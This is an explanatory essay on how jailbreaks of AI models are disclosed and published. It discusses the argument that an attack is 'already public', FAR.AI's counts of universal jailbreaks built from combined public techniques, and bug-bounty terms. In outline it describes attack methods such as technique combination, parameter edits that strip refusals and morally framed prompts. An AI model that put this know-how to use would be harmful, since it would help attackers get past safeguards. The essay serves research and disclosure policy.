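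Disclosing a redaction is much better than silently leaving something out, because readers at least know where the gap is. But it doesn't rule out silent omissions elsewhere. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a redacted incident, and The Next Web noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing Anthropic, had the power to demand an outside audit but hadn't used it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report moderately reassuring on the assumption that Anthropic wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers outside the company cannot test.

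An outside reviewer can check some of what a developer withholds from the public. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) describes how, in 2025, the company showed all the removed text to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the removals were appropriate. For part of the February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark every place where its conclusions depended on evidence the public couldn't see. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to rely only on the company selling the product.

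The risk of misuse can justify withholding a working prompt, a classifier's training examples or a technical step toward a weapon. It rarely justifies withholding the threat model, meaning the kind of attacker, access and budget the developer assumed and the attackers it excluded. Knowing that a safeguard was built to withstand a skilled person for 40 hours doesn't help that person much. Commercial sensitivity is an even weaker reason to withhold these details, because it could cover almost any embarrassing limit. A developer could label each removal as due to misuse risk or commercial sensitivity, so that readers can tell them apart.

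What a safeguard blocks also tends not to stay secret. Moussouris points out that a refusal itself probably leaks information, and anyone with an account can collect refusals. Publishing the four categories gave patient attackers little they couldn't have worked out, and gave customers and officials a standard for judging the next reported jailbreak.

Hiding a safeguard altogether can mislead outside testers about a model's abilities. Simula criticized Anthropic for using a background measure to reduce the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Two days after launch, Anthropic changed its handling of requests related to building advanced AI models so that flagged ones would go to an Opus model. If a safeguard quietly makes answers worse, an outside tester may mistake a strong model behind a filter for a weak one and conclude that an attacker who got past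 the filter would gain very little.

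## Publishing attack methods that are already public

Academic researchers also have to decide what to keep secret. Readers can't judge a defense without a description of the attacks it was tested against, but that description may also help attackers. Authors often answer this concern by saying that the attacks are already public. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, justifies not warning the affected companies before publication on the grounds that its successful jailbreaks relied on widely known ways of framing a request.

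The argument that an attack is already public works best for static tests. Someone who runs a list of old jailbreaks against a new defense can truthfully say that the whole list was public. But a convincing test also needs adaptive attacks, which produce new prompts even when the search method is old. If every attack in a paper was already public, the test of its defense was probably weak.

### The harm a publication adds

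Authors should weigh the added harm of publishing, given what attackers can already find, against the benefit to defenders of being able to check the claim. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) provide a framework for this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether attackers could use the knowledge and whether they would have obtained it anyway. Publication helps attackers most in the "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

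Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a chatbot. Fifty of them could work out a particular jailbreak themselves, 300 (including those 50) could use it after reading how it works, and 900 could use it if given the exact prompt. Publishing the method would help up to 250 more people, and publishing the prompt up to 850. If 200 of those 250 have already read about the method on a forum, describing it again would help only 50, but publishing the prompt would still help 650. The harm these people can do depends on what the chatbot gives them that other tools don't, and on how long the jailbreak keeps working.

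Publishing a well-known attack again also has less benefit, because defenders can already read about it. *Moral Combat* (2026), which presents a jailbreak that makes harmful requests look morally motivated, defends publication by arguing that transparency raises awareness and pushes developers to build better safeguards. That is a reasonable argument for publishing a new attack, but authors can't use it if they also say that everyone already knows their attack.

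Even when an attack is well known, a defense paper can add evidence about whether its defense stops that attack. Other researchers need to be able to check this evidence. Qi and colleagues, for example, used the original code to expose the weaknesses of RepNoise and TAR.

Some authors judge the risk of publishing their prompts by how simple the prompts are. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tests whether models can find flaws in WordPress plug-ins, and promises to publish its prompts because they consist of well-known structures and keywords. Publishing a simple prompt saves an attacker little work, but the model's response to it can still be harmful. For example, the prompt "Fix this code" led to export controls on Fable 5. A better reason to expect little harm from the WordPress study is that it looked for publicly known flaws in old versions of the plug-ins.

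### Two meanings of "already public"

"Already public" can mean that attackers know the method, or that they can get the same help elsewhere. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses both arguments in its ethics statement. It says that most jailbreaking code is open-source, so malicious users already have the means to attack. It also says that search engines can find all the information the researchers tried to get from the models.

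A model that writes a working exploit for a particular program gives the attacker something that no search engine returns. The argument that attackers could find the same information with a search engine therefore holds only when a model repeats what is on the web, which may be the case for many requests in a jailbreak benchmark.

On Anthropic's draft severity scale, an attack is rated as more severe if its technique is already public, because it gets the full score for discoverability. But the whole rating drops to zero if other tools already give the help that the attack obtains.

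Anthropic illustrates the second case with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. This would have been a severe jailbreak in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output gives an attacker nothing new and ranks at the bottom of the scale.

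An author who calls a technique "already public" may therefore be giving a reason to rate the jailbreak as more severe. That doesn't make publication wrong, because the scale measures how dangerous the jailbreak already is, while the author has to estimate how much the paper would add to that danger. If anyone can already find the technique, describing it again may add little.

| | Other tools give the same help | Only this model gives the help |
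|---|---|---|
| **Attackers know the method** | The paper adds little harm | The danger is high, but the paper adds to it only if it improves the method or spreads it further |
| **Attackers don't know the method** | The paper adds little harm now, but the method may later unlock something worse | The paper can add the most harm |

An attack can also be more or less public. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think tank's proposal for how the US government should handle jailbreaks, rates what a jailbreak unlocks separately from how far it has spread. Its scale for spread distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt. A paper that prints a working prompt for a technique known only in outline therefore makes the attack more public.

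The comparison with other tools can also change. An author who checked in January whether weaker models could give the same help may need to check again in June, and the answer may differ between products. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique poses very different risks when used against a customer-service chatbot and against a model with access to a company's production systems.

### What republication can add

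A new publication can make old methods more dangerous by collecting them in one place, automating them, updating them for current models, or showing which ones still work. A recent study gives some idea of how much each of these helps attackers.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. These figures come from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), a study by FAR.AI, the AI-testing nonprofit that Gleave runs.

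Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories and online communities, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million valid ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, which covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon.

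| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

All of these attacks were static, so the zeros don't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would withstand an attacker who adapts. The counts for the other two models are probably too low, because the automated judges missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labeled sample. The study didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.

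According to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes. Updating them took more work. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly, because developers block the ones that circulate widely, so they usually wrote a new version based on the same idea. In this case, the ideas were already public, but the prompts that worked were not.

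Automation made the search cheap. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, assuming the attacker already has the FAR.AI software. For attackers without it, the figures show only which model is easier to break. If someone released such software, the estimates would be close to what those attackers would actually pay.

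Knowing which techniques still worked may have helped the most. The expert and the random search drew from the same collection, but a combination the expert chose was about 12 times as likely as a random one to produce a universal jailbreak on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. A published ranking of techniques would save a novice many failed attempts, though it wouldn't supply all of the expert's judgment. A defense paper that reports a success rate for each attack publishes a small ranking like this. Readers need those rates because an average can hide the one attack that works, so the safer choice is to print the rates and leave out the prompts.

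*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes software that keeps its own record of strategies that have worked and reuses them. The paper treats the software's prompts, logs and stored records as sensitive for this reason. That seems right even if every recorded strategy came from a public source.

Timm and colleagues' study also benefited defenders. Developers received the full report before publication, and the public version shows customers and governments that two companies had failed to stop attacks that their competitors could stop. But the study weakens the claim that publicity leads to fixes, because two of the four models were still vulnerable to techniques that had circulated in public, even though defenses existed.

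### Whether security's openness carries over to AI

Security researchers usually publish software flaws once the maker has had time to fix them. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its text-generating model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Researchers who published similar models defended their decision with arguments borrowed from security research. They said that malicious people could easily build their own models, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy offered poor protection.

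Shevlane and Dafoe argue that these claims hold for software because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. Another reason they give is that attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw without help.

Where those facts don't hold, publication can do more harm than good. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI often resembles the lock problem more than the software problem. When criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive, they exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that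 a significant fraction of AI publications would make misuse worse on balance, though they leave out the other benefits of open science.

They wrote before public chatbots existed, and mainly about what AI could do to society rather than ways around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak of a hosted model looks more like a software flaw, because one company controls the model and can change its safeguards for every user at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google disagrees, and has said such problems need long-term work across several disciplines.

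Both can be right, because "fix" can mean blocking one technique or removing the flaw behind it, as a software patch does. A developer can quickly train a classifier to recognize one technique, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report, but the classifier may miss the next rewording. CNAS argues that models learn the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests from examples and can never learn it perfectly. The case for publishing is therefore strong for a particular prompt that the developer of a hosted model has already blocked, and weaker for a general method that keeps producing new prompts.

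Describing a defense can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, whose developers also built a detector for them. When they used the detector to discard the articles it recognized, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of a published filter could screen attacks in the same way. A defense that follows Kerckhoffs's principle has to withstand such an attacker, so this risk is a reason to test against one before publishing rather than to hide the design.

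Shevlane and Dafoe would also reject part of the "already public" argument. They accept that a paper does less harm if attackers would have discovered its contents anyway. But they don't think authors should justify publishing a paper by arguing that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that it adds little to the existing literature. They think authors should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

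As the Log4Shell example shows, a capability scores zero once other tools provide it, so each new tool or paper can make the next one look harmless. Ten papers that each add a little can together turn a vague idea for an attack into a working program, and every paper after the first can cite the earlier ones as an excuse for publishing.

Taken literally, though, the rule goes too far. If a prompt has been on a forum for two years, leaving it out of a paper won't stop attackers who already know it from using it. It makes more sense for researchers to consider what attackers can already find and use, but not what other people might publish later, and to treat any improvement to the method as new.

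### Models that nobody can recall

If a researcher reports a jailbreak of a hosted model, the developer can block it before the paper appears. The developer of an open-weight model can improve the next version but can't alter the copies that people have already downloaded. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, promises developers early warning of a security flaw only if a specific, feasible fix exists, which is often not the case for downloaded copies.

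A company that runs an open-weight model in its own product can still put a filter in front of the model, so warning the company about an attack may help. But nobody has a complete list of these companies, and warning all of them would be close to publishing the attack.

On the other hand, a new jailbreak may add little harm here, because the attacker has an easier option. *Willing but Unable* (2026) studies a known way of editing an open-weight model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. The researchers applied it to coding models to produce insecure code, which other researchers need to train software that detects flaws. They argue that anyone able to use the technique "does not require this paper", since public tools exist and any introduction to the subject explains the flaw involved.

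This argument covers both meanings of "already public" and is convincing for this flaw. As a general rule it is incomplete, because a clear guide can help people who couldn't quite manage with the public tools alone. The risk also depends on what the model can do, since editing a model removes its refusals but gives it no new abilities. The same edit may unlock much more in next year's open-weight models.

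Attacks found on open-weight models can also work on hosted ones. In CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a guest describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that worked directly on leading commercial systems. Researchers who have attacked only a small open-weight model should therefore try the attack on hosted models before assuming that no company needs a warning.

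### What to release

Authors can choose how much of an attack to publish. Each option gives readers a different ability to check the claim.

| Release | What other researchers can check | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full code and prompts | They can rerun the test and vary it | A working attack until someone fixes the target |
| Method without working prompts | They can judge whether the attack suited the defense, and rebuild it with some effort | A head start for those with skill |
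| Full material on request | Approved researchers can rerun the test, but others have to trust them | Little, unless the material leaks |
| Aggregate results only | They can compare the figures but can't tell a strong defense from a weak attack | Mainly which systems are easiest to attack |

Developers can use a full release for more than checking. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points out that they can train models on published jailbreaks to make the models more resistant. Its researchers shared their material with leading AI companies before making it public.

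Notifying companies before publication matters, as does giving them enough time to respond. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its researchers notified OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on January 21, 2026, and that the disclosure process was still under way when they submitted the paper. They also provide a database of attack features and prompt templates so that others can reproduce the work. Such a database collects and automates attacks, so it is a weak defense of releasing it before the disclosure process is finished to say that some of its contents were already public.

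*ADVERSA* describes the general framings that worked but leaves out the exact prompts, on the grounds that publishing them could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. Anyone who wants to test the attack must then rebuild it, and the rebuilt version may perform differently. Nasr and colleagues' search attack, for example, did much worse when another team ran it in their own setup. If a rebuilt attack fails, readers can't tell whether the defense works or the attack was rebuilt badly.

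Access on request reduces that problem for those who get it. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. Newcomers may not qualify, even though they sometimes find what established researchers missed. *ADVERSA* asks researchers to write to its author, so access depends on one person continuing to reply.

Aggregate results are the safest to publish but the hardest to check. They are reasonable for comparing models over time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, publishes results for each model but keeps the test questions private. It does this to keep the test valid rather than to prevent misuse, since a model trained on the questions might do well without being any safer. But aggregate results aren't enough to show that a new defense works. A 2% attack success rate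 means little if readers don't know how the attack worked or how often it succeeded without the defense.

For most defense papers, the best compromise is to publish the method, the number of attempts and the results for each attack, and to give reviewers the working prompts in confidence. Authors can release the prompts once developers have blocked them. If the prompts work only on a research prototype, there is much less reason to withhold them.

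Few papers explain why they publish or withhold attack methods. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers that present AI agents for hacking computer systems. Twenty-one released their code, and another six printed offensive prompts without releasing the full code. Four cited security reasons for withholding the code or restricting access, and the other 23 didn't mention availability. Although 31 papers acknowledged that others could misuse the work, only eight reported a concrete countermeasure.

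Papers that acknowledged the risk of misuse were no more cautious about releasing their code or prompts. Of the 27 papers that released either, 70% acknowledged the risk, compared with 44% of the rest. Only two of the 54 papers said that better models would make their agents more open to abuse. Happe and Cito caution that they could assess only what the papers reported, so some authors may have taken precautions without mentioning them.

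Authors are also judging their own work, which they want to publish. *AI-Cyber Workstream*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes an alternative in which experts review all of the group's material on AI and cyber threats before publication. A reviewer can ask what a paper adds to the public methods, a question that authors don't answer by saying the methods are public.

Libon and colleagues, who attacked antidistillation sampling, a defense against copying a model, write in their impact statement that their attacks "rely solely on techniques documented in previous work" and introduce no new attack capabilities. The individual techniques, which include deleting repeated text and asking a question again, were indeed already public. But the paper also shows that together they largely defeat the defense, and a competitor who wanted to copy a protected model might not have known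 that.

The comparison still favors publication, and for better reasons than the one in the impact statement. Anyone who read the defended answers would notice the repetition, and a competitor with the skill to train a model could probably work out the rest. Allouah and colleagues independently found that such defenses did much worse against an attacker who adapted. The likely harm is cheaper copying, which could matter if the copies lack the original's safeguards, but the paper doesn't give anyone a new weapon. Providers also learn that letting customers supply the first word of an answer weakens the defense, and they can remove that feature.

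## How security researchers disclose attacks, from software bugs to AI safeguards

Someone who finds a new way to attack another company's system has to decide whom to tell and how long to wait before telling everyone else. Security researchers have argued about both questions since the 1980s, and people who write disclosure rules for AI mostly start from the customs that resulted.

### From CERT/CC to bug bounties

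In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and stalled thousands of computers. Administrators at many sites tried to work out how it spread, but they had no central organization to call, and some had disconnected from the network they would have used to compare notes. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency funded a coordination center, now called CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the center takes reports of flaws, arranges fixes with all the affected companies and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out.

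That settled whom to tell, but it didn't make companies fix flaws quickly. In its early years CERT/CC generally published nothing until a fix existed, so a company that never fixed a flaw could keep it quiet while its customers didn't know they were at risk. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted flaws in full, often with working attack code, whether or not there was a fix. This practice, called full disclosure, let administrators protect themselves and shamed companies into acting, but attackers read the list too.

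Most of the field eventually accepted a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company first and the public later, after a fix or an agreed delay. The period of silence is called an embargo. In 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a fix existed. Many companies called the practice "responsible disclosure" until Microsoft switched to "coordinated" in 2010. The older name implied that researchers who got tired of waiting and published were irresponsible.

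Embargoes still tended to grow longer whenever a company asked for more time. In response, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, set a fixed 90-day deadline in 2014. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that sticking to the deadline might hurt customers. A month later Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that had already scheduled a fix.

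Bug bounties, which are payments for reported flaws, give a reason to report to researchers who might otherwise stay silent or sell to a criminal. Netscape paid for flaws in its browser as early as 1995, and Google and Microsoft started large programs in the 2010s. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, count millions of volunteer researchers, and thousands of organizations that now run disclosure or bounty programs. A good program also sets out what researchers may test and how. It often includes a safe harbor, the company's promise not to sue or penalize people who test in good faith.

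### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

The most cited evidence is a 2010 study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, which Longpre and colleagues also cite. It used records from CERT/CC and a commercial database to measure how publishing a flaw affected the release of a patch. Publication multiplied the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment by nearly 2.5. If a company had a 1% chance of releasing its patch on any day while the flaw was secret, the chance would rise to about 2.5% a day after publication. At constant rates, the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 40.

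This evidence is about the effect of publication, but a deadline works through the threat of publication. A company that believes the threat may hurry to release a fix before anything is published, and that effect would not be counted in the comparison. The comparison could also overstate the effect of publication, because people may be more willing to publish when they know a fix is close.

In 2022, Google's Project Zero reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported to them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Companies had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under the 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. The trend is consistent with deadlines speeding up fixes, but there was no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline, and companies were also getting better at delivering updates over those years.

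Neither set of figures shows whether 45 days, 90 days or some other deadline is best. A quick patch protects people only if they install it, and attackers can read the published details on the same day as everyone else.

### Why jailbreaks fit these customs poorly

An engineer can usually confirm a reported software bug by running the same program on the same input and watching it fail again. A jailbreak, however, may work on only one try in ten. If tries are independent, an engineer who makes three has a 73% chance of seeing only refusals, and may close the report as a mistake. It takes 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

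Checking a fix takes even more work. To be 95% confident that the jailbreak now succeeds less than 1% of the time, the engineer must see it fail 299 times in a row. The researcher who reported the jailbreak may not be able to check the fix at all because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, users of hosted software often can't see which version they are using.

A jailbreak may also work on models from several developers. Many software products can likewise contain the same faulty component, and CERT/CC has long experience of coordinating such cases. One corrected component can often repair all of those products, but developers of separately trained models each have to find and test their own remedy. If one developer blocks a jailbreak within a week and another never does, publishing after 60 days exposes the second developer's users, while waiting for the slowest developer removes the pressure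 that a deadline is supposed to create.

An embargo normally ends when the developer fixes the flaw, but a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave the underlying weakness in place. Whether the embargo should end at that point depends on what the researcher and the developer agreed would count as a fix, and they may never have discussed it.

### One report for many developers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025), by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy, proposes a system for disclosing flaws in AI. Two of the 34, Longpre and Appel, summarize the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, asking for a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports on. Longpre told Stanford HAI, for *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), that people were either emailing flaws discreetly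 to a developer, never to be heard of again, or shaming the company on social media.

The proposed report identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, it should also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output, so that an engineer who can't reproduce the flaw in three tries knows to keep testing. The coordination center would send each report to everyone who could act on it, including companies that host the model or build products on it, and later release it to the public. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the embargo and decide whether to extend it on request.

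Longpre and Appel also want developers to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher broke the developer's rules for testing. A developer's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and either prohibition, read broadly, could cover the work of finding flaws. Stanford HAI reports that the proposal also covers account bans, which are a more immediate worry for researchers who need an account to do their work.

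*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the disclosure advocates at Disclose.io, examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbor for AI-assisted security research in any of them. Although the bills regulate developers rather than researchers, Disclose.io expects them to discourage such research. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk, and developers may struggle to distinguish a researcher scanning a system for flaws from an attacker.

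The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure, according to Longpre and colleagues. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* describes a technical standard that applies coordinated disclosure to AI systems and encourages independent security testing. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has an interest in reading the standard broadly.

Longpre and several co-authors then built FLARE-AI, a tool for the reports. While designing it, they surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and asked 49 experts from 32 organizations to comment on early versions. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, and a form run by MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs security flaws, had 53. Developers wanted to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, but of these details, most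 forms included only the model's name. People who receive reports wanted long forms, although the people who find flaws preferred short ones.

FLARE-AI's reporting form requires six fields and offers up to 30, showing only those that earlier answers make relevant. A reporter can send the completed report to several developers, CERT/CC and public incident databases at once. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more. At its release in July 2026, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Longpre and colleagues give no figures yet on whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

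They also acknowledge that collecting unfixed flaws in one place would create a target for attackers. FLARE-AI therefore stores no reports by default, and reporters can download a report and deliver it themselves. The coordination center proposed in 2025 would find this risk harder to avoid, because it would need a record of what was still secret to manage embargoes.

### What a report should say about the attacker

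Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports by email and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Replicating a jailbreak confirms that the report is true, but to judge how dangerous the jailbreak is and how soon to deal with it, the developer also needs to know what kind of attacker could use it and what they would gain.

FLARE-AI's form asks about the attacker if the reporter answers that someone with bad intent could use the flaw. Its sample report describes how a researcher extracted part of a commercial model's parameters. The report lists the attacker's resources as "direct query access, black box" and the objective as a privacy compromise. The resources entry describes the attacker's access but omits how many queries the attack took and what they cost, so the developer can't tell from it whether a student or only a large company could afford to repeat the attack.

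To illustrate what a fuller report could contain, suppose a researcher gets a model to write an exploit for a flaw in printer software.

| Detail | Entry | What the developer can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The exploit took control of a test printer | Whether the answer was real |
| Access | Ordinary paid account; website; model version and date given | Which safeguards were running |
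| Attempts | One prompt, 60 tries, 6 working exploits | How reliable the technique is |
| Skill | Two days of prompting; no hacking experience, but a printer to test on | How much effort an attack takes |
| Range | 3 of 20 other hacking tasks also worked | How broad the jailbreak is |
| Alternatives | Two other public models failed in 60 tries each | What the attacker gains |
| Source | Adapted from a forum post; new wording unpublished | How easily others could find it |
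| Plans | Publication in 60 days; one other developer told | How long there is to respond |

Six successes in 60 tries is a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 20%. The developer also needs to know what happened in the other 54 tries. If the model refused, anyone can see that and try again. If it wrote exploits that looked right but didn't run, a novice without a test printer might be unable to pick out the good ones. Under its draft severity scale, Anthropic would give the second case a lower score for capability gain because the attacker still has to supply expert judgment.

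The last two rows of the table can work against responsible researchers. Anthropic's scale treats confidential techniques as less severe than public ones, so a researcher who responsibly keeps a technique confidential lowers the rank of their own finding, and the developer may fix it after a jailbreak that somebody has posted online. That order makes sense for protecting people in the short term, but it means a confidential report needs a deadline, because otherwise the developer has little reason ever to address it. Yet Longpre and colleagues found that among the forms they surveyed, only those of CERT/CC and Google's vulnerability program asked about the reporter's publication plans or whether the flaw was already public.

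### Sixty days, with exceptions

In August 2026, Transluce published its rules for disclosing flaws it finds while testing AI systems. It promises to notify developers of new security vulnerabilities before going public, and will generally wait no more than 60 days after notifying them. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

The promise depends on what counts as a security vulnerability. Transluce requires that people widely agree the flaw is undesirable, that malicious users could soon do concrete harm with it, and that a specific, feasible fix exists. Most weaknesses in safeguards don't qualify, but universal jailbreaks and those that give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons generally do. Transluce classifies most other problems as behavioral flaws, including flattery, manipulation and bad responses to users in a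 mental health crisis. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these first.

It is sensible to embargo some findings and publish others immediately, because an embargo can also do harm. Parents can immediately use a report that a chatbot encourages self-harm, and attackers gain little from it. But publicizing a prompt that unlocks help with a weapon mostly benefits people who want to misuse it.

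The requirement of a feasible fix is harder to apply. A universal jailbreak that exploits a basic ability of the model might have no specific fix, so it would fail Transluce's definition even though Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as an example. On Anthropic's scale, the lack of a near-term fix counts toward a higher severity rating. Each rule has a reason, since a private warning is less useful when nobody can fix the flaw, and such a flaw is more dangerous. But the developer should still get the warning, because it could watch for the technique or restrict access.

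Transluce's policy also has exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially for models that nobody can patch, and it may hold back some of its attack prompts to test later whether a fix works. It redacts private personal information. It may give no advance notice to a developer that retaliates against researchers or lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, which gives developers a practical reason to adopt such a policy. When Transluce tests a system under a confidentiality agreement, the agreement can override Transluce's rules. A developer that grants special access can therefore negotiate away the 60-day limit, although Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its rules as far as the agreement allows.

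Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The standard requires evaluators to publish and apply a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities they find during their work. Most criticism of the standard concerns evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its checklist covers evaluators who work for the company while testing it, but not those who left it last month or have a job offer from it. However, AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts of interest, which an honest evaluator could read as covering a job offer.

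Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. An evaluator who follows the rules and publishes an embarrassing flaw on day 61 may still not be invited back.

### Bounties that require silence

Most independent researchers have no privileged access to lose, but they may have nobody to report an attack to. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, analyzed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. According to Longpre and colleagues, the study found that many vendors had no clearly defined reporting channel and that others accepted reports of only narrow kinds of security flaw.

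Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the same complaint about the leading developers. In their August 2026 essay, they write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that the route for the most dangerous ones runs through bounties with non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's two programs differ a great deal:

| | Biology bounty | Cyber jailbreak program |
|---|---|---|
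| Who may report | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Anyone |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak | None |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the timing is agreed with Anthropic |
| Telling other developers | Not clearly permitted | Explicitly permitted |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants a free version of the model and a set of harmful biology questions to make it answer. Anthropic determines the payment using an internal rubric, which it applies at its sole discretion. Participants may say that the program exists and that they took part. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's biology bounty has similar terms, and its agreement covers all prompts, outputs and findings.

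There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. Questions chosen because their answers would help someone make a biological weapon should stay private, and so should the answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object that the agreements also hide that a jailbreak existed even after the developer has fixed it, which protects the company's reputation more than the public. They would let researchers describe a finding in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed, and tell governments and other affected developers at any time.

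They suspect that Anthropic opened its cyber program because the government intervened over Fable 5, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing supports this, but cyber and biological information also differ. A company can patch the software that an exploit attacks, while nobody can recall published instructions for a weapon. That difference justifies keeping biological answers secret permanently, but it doesn't obviously justify doing the same for a prompting technique that no longer works.

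Anthropic has already loosened an agreement of this kind in another setting. Organizations that used its Mythos model to search for software flaws had signed confidentiality terms. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic changed the terms so that JPMorganChase could share its findings with smaller banks, which use some of the same software but didn't have the model.

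Google has no program for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Its vulnerability program accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives and found that neither has room to explain how a jailbreak works. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form for unlawful content, which Google doesn't promise to act on.

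Google's reason is a fair one for not promising a fix in 90 days, and perhaps for not paying a bounty on every new wording, but a poor one for having no way to receive a detailed report. Even if the underlying weakness takes years to fix, the developer can use the report to block the technique or check whether anyone has used it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute the premise, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

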